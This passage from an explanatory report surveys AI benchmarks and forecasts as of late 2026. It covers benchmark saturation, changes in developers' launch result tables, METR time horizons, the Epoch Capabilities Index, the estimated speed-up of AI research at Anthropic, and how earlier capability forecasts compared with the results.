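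Tests with human judges lose their usefulness in a different way, if at all. On AA-3D, people rate the interactive 3D scenes that models build, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 1318 to 1271. If the scale works like chess ratings, Astra would win about 57% of direct comparisons. A later model can always score higher, because the ratings are relative to other models. But judges may become unable to tell very good scenes apart, and the ratings would then converge without reaching a maximum.

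### What OpenAI reported in 2023 and 2026

Saturation gives developers a reason to change tests, and their launch results show which new ones they choose. The main table of academic benchmarks in the GPT-4 Technical Report, from March 2023, has seven tests: MMLU, HumanEval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and four tests of science, reading and common sense. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has 40 rows. The two tables compare as follows, sorted by kind of task.

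| Kind of test | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and cybersecurity | 1 | 11 |
| Office and other professional work | 0 | 9 |
| Scientific and medical work | 0 | 5 |
| Exams, puzzles and long documents | 6 | 8 |
| Safe and honest behaviour | 0 | 6 |
| Index of several kinds | 0 | 1 |
| Robots | 0 | 0 |
| Imitating or persuading people | 0 | 0 |
| Unsolved problems | 0 | 0 |

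Some of these choices are debatable. FrontierMath Tier 4 counts as an exam here because the people who wrote its problems know the answers, and ARC-AGI-3 counts as a puzzle although it consists of games. The GPT-4 report also includes results outside its academic table, among them safety tests and many exams written for people, from the US bar exam to sommelier tests. Adding those exams would make exams an even larger share of the 2023 column.

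None of the seven academic tests from 2023 is among the 40 rows of the 2026 table. Coding, cybersecurity and professional work make up half of the table, compared with one test in seven for GPT-4. The tasks include finding information on the web, producing engineering designs and transcribing string quartets from images of the printed music. This is a large change, mainly from answering questions to doing work on a computer. No row requires a model to control a robot, pass as a person or solve an open problem.

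The table still includes some older tests, such as GPQA Diamond, which no longer separates the best models, and the first edition of ARC-AGI, which is older than GPT-4. Nine of the rows that measure ability rather than safety have scores of 95% or more. One of these is FrontierMath Tier 4. The best score by an OpenAI model in October 2025 was 13%, and eleven months later Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. The lowest scores are mostly on newer tests of practical work, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench and 37.1% on the biology test GeneBench Pro.

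OpenAI advertised discoveries in the text of the announcement, without a success rate. One concerned prime numbers that lie close together. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

### The launches of November 2026

The next generation of launches kept much the same mix. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional documents, computer use and web design, coding, cybersecurity and safety. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the tests OpenAI cited include one each of multistep professional work, legal assignments and coding. Two others concern science. In one of them, the Vals Science Index, a model interprets real biological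 data and runs experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. This resembles research, although the simulation's builders already know how it works.

Anthropic gave physical tasks and discoveries a more prominent place. The opening of *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" and says that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics. It also reports that they took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A developer would probably not have opened a launch this way in 2023. But most of these results are single achievements rather than success rates.

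Developers also choose what to publish. Eight of the 40 rows in OpenAI's September table come from tests labelled internal, which outsiders can't repeat. Thirteen rows give no score for any other company's model, so customers can't use them to compare companies.

Outside testers fill some of these gaps. On the coding index run by Artificial Analysis, which also supplied the robot scores above, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, mainly because it left out important facts more often on one test. OpenAI's launch claims can still be correct, since they were largely about cleaner code and lower costs, but someone who read only the launch announcement would probably expect the coding scores to have risen.

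The field's targets moved, though less than the variety of new benchmarks suggests. In their own results tables, developers shifted towards tests of longer work on computers. They added robots and discoveries to their announcements later, mostly as demonstrations. Academic researchers and safety institutes still do most of the testing of imitation and persuasion.

### What a near-perfect score can hide

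Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a valid test is saturated, with the best models all scoring near the maximum, those models may have mastered the task. But an average score doesn't show whether a model would get the same question right every time.

Two models with the same score on a single try can differ in how consistently they answer correctly. If one model always fails the same 3% of questions and always gets the others right, it scores 97% however many times it has to repeat its answers. If another has a 3% chance of a slip on every attempt at every question, it also scores 97% on a single try, but its chance of getting a question right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%. A rule that gave credit only for five correct answers in a row would therefore put the two models 11 points apart.

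Occasional mistakes matter most in long tasks, as they did for robots doing chores with many steps. A stricter rule could therefore reveal useful differences between models that look equally good. It would also save money, because testers could rerun old questions instead of paying experts to write new ones.

Under the stricter rule, requiring more repetitions lowers a model's score even if the model stays the same, so two consistency scores are comparable only if they use the same number of tries. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair human baseline would have to follow the same rule.

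### Mistakes in seeing

Models that do well on hard exams can still misread pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that models were consistently weak at tasks people can do easily by looking. Its 2,876 short questions cover 21 kinds of task, from reading text in an image to following moving objects. The researchers removed ambiguous questions and checked that each picture contained the evidence for the answer, so that a wrong answer would more likely come from a failure to see than from a misunderstanding. These checks address a fault in some earlier picture tests, where a model could guess some answers from the wording alone.

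Models can be better than people at some visual tasks, though. *FlowBench* (2026) tests the ability to work out where things would be in a scene after an imagined change. On real-world scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category.

| Type of question in *FlowBench*, real scenes | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, such as which object is closer | 87.2% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
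| Distance limits, such as how many objects are near | 71.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |

People had particular trouble with distances and often answered as if nothing in the scene had moved. On simulated scenes, however, people beat all the models that had no special training for the task. The exact gaps are uncertain because the people and the models answered different selections of questions.

The choice of tasks explains much of the apparent conflict. *HumanSightBench* deliberately collects tasks that people find easy, so it is likely to include some on which people outperform machines. People would score poorly on a test built from distance estimates. Neither kind of test settles whether machines see as well as people overall, but the weaknesses that *HumanSightBench* found could affect an agent in any job that involves screenshots, forms or camera images.

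Testing models on whole jobs can also reveal problems that high benchmark scores don't show. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of results from many benchmarks.

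## Common scales and forecasts

A model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond and 65% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 isn't necessarily better at science than at programming, because the second test may be harder. A test that stays useful for only two years also can't measure ten years of improvement. Researchers have therefore tried to build scales that outlast single tests. One method measures how long tasks take people, and another estimates each test's difficulty from the scores of models that took several tests. Forecasters then extend the trends on these scales into the future.

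### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks against the clock. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people know as little about the project as the model does, which makes them more like new contractors than experienced employees. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally,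 METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. The model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. Real results don't fit a curve exactly, so METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. A second model with the same h but a β of 0.6 would also pass half of the four-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

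A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon should pass about half of such tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

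### Too few long tasks

When a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks, very few results determine where the curve crosses 50%. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, 31 of which took eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. A month later, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

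The estimate also depends on the method. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

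Longer tasks are also harder to add because someone has to find out how long they take people. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, an agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. Models have rebuilt one program of about 16,000 lines. Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main developer, guessed on Epoch AI's podcast that rebuilding it would take an experienced engineer several weeks, but he called the guess extremely speculative.

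METR published a new measurement on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year, compared with just under fourfold between 2019 and 2025, when the length doubled a little less than twice a year.

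The rise from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September is roughly one doubling every four months, which fits the faster pace. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the February figure was very uncertain.

A time horizon of a work week is also too long for tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

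*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason not to use a horizon for tidy software tasks to predict how long an AI can do research without help. It doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, since METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

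### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and tests on one scale without timing people on tasks. In a simplified version, a model with capability C scores 1/(1 + e^(D − C)) on a test with difficulty D. A statistical program estimates every C and D together from all the available scores. In the full index, scores can also rise more steeply with capability on some tests than on others.

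Suppose model A scores 88% on an old test and 50% on a new one. The new test is two units harder by the formula. Model B takes only the new test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above A. Model C takes only the old test and also scores 73%, which puts it one unit below A. B is therefore two units ahead of C, although they never took the same test.

Such links work only while the tests still separate the models. On the simplified scale, scores of 98% and 99% are 0.7 units apart, but on a test with 100 questions that difference is one answer, which a single error in the answer key could explain.

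The index is also based on the assumption that one number describes a model well enough. This is fairly safe for exams and coding tests, where the same models tend to do well, but less safe for robot tests. GPT-6.2 Astra is far higher on Playground's robot index than its coding scores predict, so a link through Astra would make robot tests look easier than a link through a Gemini model would. The assumption can fail completely for conversation. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o won about the same share of games in the San Diego Turing tests, so a scale linked through those games would rank them equally.

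Even among similar tests, the scale ranks models more reliably than it measures the distance between them. A differently shaped curve could stretch the top of the scale and make recent progress look faster without changing any model's rank. A claim that progress has doubled in speed may therefore depend on the choice of curve.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR made such an estimate in November 2026, using Anthropic's internal version of the index. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

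Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

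Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the pace of progress. Unreleased internal models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports.

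Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR took no payment and could still publish its main conclusions and a list of what was missing, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published numbers support some acceleration, but readers have to rely a good deal on METR's judgement to decide whether it is closer to 1.4 or 2.

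Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on this project, bases a forecast on the result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra argues that if overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. If faster research then produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

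This calculation squares its starting figure, so the result is very sensitive to it. If algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast, the speed-up in labour would be 2.25 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The ten-times figure is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff have informally reported for themselves, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

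### The Metaculus question

Other forecasts have a fixed list of conditions. Since 2020 the forecasting website Metaculus has asked when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. A "single unified software system" has to meet four conditions:

| Condition | What the question requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | At least 90% on the first try on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises | Probably within current models' ability |
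| Exams | At least 90% on average on MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject | Average met, minimum for every subject uncertain |
| Conversation | Reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Not met in the San Diego experiments |
| Assembly | Building a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people | No sign of success in the physical trials |

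The wording makes some of these conditions harder than they sound. Judges in an adversarial Turing test are instructed to expose the machine with difficult questions, while the longest preregistered San Diego games lasted 15 minutes, used text only and had ordinary people as judges. Other details make the question easier. One good demonstration is enough for the Turing test or the car, and a sufficiently similar test can count.

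Whether a model meets the exam condition may depend on faulty questions. OpenAI's o1 averaged more than 90% on MMLU in 2024, but Gema and colleagues found faults in 57% of the virology questions they checked. If that rate holds for the whole subject, a model that answers every sound question correctly gets 43%, and it must match the answer key on 56% of the faulty questions to reach 75%. This is possible because some faulty questions still have a usable key, but matching the key on such questions isn't a good test of virology. Faulty hidden tests could likewise keep a strong programmer below 90% on APPS.

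In 2020 the median forecast was roughly half a century away, but by the end of 2024 it was around 2031. Much of the change came in 2022 and 2023, as language models rapidly improved. Because the system has to meet all four conditions, the date now depends mainly on the two expected to take longest, the long conversation and the model car. The forecast is a poor guide to when AI will transform office work or mathematics, because neither requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

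### Forecasts with results

Forecasts of benchmark results are easier to score. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

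*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake on two measures. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025, as a commenter noted on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Another commenter read its chart as showing an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of that year.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
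| Longest 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About a work week by November |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of August 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | A little over 1 hour for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 |

A 40-hour week is at the top of Cotra's middle range, and one result in five should fall above such a range, so the forecast was low but not badly wrong.

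SWE-bench scores rose by only about half as much as *AI 2027* predicted. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, and it rose by 11 points instead of the predicted 21. No model had reached 85% by February 2026, though OpenAI's audit suggests that faulty tests may have kept scores below that level. If nobody has checked the hidden tests, a score forecast can be wrong even when the forecaster is right about programming ability.

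The *AI 2027* scenario may have underestimated how quickly AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz reads METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. Forecasts of benchmark scores need to be checked separately from forecasts of their consequences.

### Does quick saturation mean quick progress?

When test after test reaches its ceiling within months, the results may overstate how quickly AI in general is improving, because test builders choose tasks just beyond what current systems can do. A task that models can already do makes a useless test, and one that nobody can imagine them doing seldom gets funding, so the tests people build are the ones models are most likely to master next.

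Suppose models improve by six units a year on the simplified scale used above for the Epoch index. If the best model scores 5% on a new test, the top score will reach 95% in about a year. If the builders choose slightly easier tasks, so that the best model starts at 27%, this will take only eight months, even though progress is equally fast. A test can therefore saturate quickly because models are improving fast, because its tasks are easy, or both, and a high saturation index doesn't distinguish between these causes.

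A benchmark's starting score only partly shows how far the test is beyond current models. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% at the start, but models that score near zero may be missing a single ability that would let them do most of the tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, they may have been missing a harness that lets them remember their reasoning.

The objection is weaker when builders aim far ahead and models still catch up. Adamczewski expected MirrorCode to be very hard, but models had solved many of its early tasks before its release. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI says that making a test on which models score zero used to be almost too easy and now takes ingenuity. If models were improving slowly, builders who had learned to aim higher should have stayed ahead for longer. However, GPQA lasted about two years, even though a new kind of model, trained to reason at length before answering, arrived during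 that time.

Tasks that people chose for reasons other than testing AI are better evidence. Mathematicians cared about Erdős's conjectures long before language models existed, so nobody had set their difficulty to suit GPT-6 Astra. Astra resolved 3% of Adamczewski and Bloom's selection within the $300 limit, which is remarkable for a machine but far from saturation. The Humanoid Olympics are weaker evidence because Holson deliberately picked tasks a little beyond the robots of the time.

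The choice of which tasks become tests is a second source of bias. Benchmark builders prefer tasks that a program can grade, and developers can use the same kind of grading to train their models by trial and error. This makes coding and mathematics easy to test and easy for models to improve at. The Remote Labor Index instead uses real freelance jobs and has people judge whether the customer would accept the result. When Burnham discussed it on the podcast, it was far from saturated, while OpenAI's GDPval was nearly saturated. One model that was asked to draw the Superman logo had submitted an unrecognisable blob.

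The rapid saturation of benchmarks is good evidence of fast progress on well-specified tasks, especially when builders tried to make the tests last, but it is much weaker evidence about work that is hard to specify or grade. Adamczewski admits to having mistakenly treated GPQA as evidence about such work, and in 2020 would have expected an AI that could answer such questions to affect the economy far more than the first such models did. Burnham thinks people expected too much of the test, which showed only that a model could answer self-contained science questions like the ones in it.
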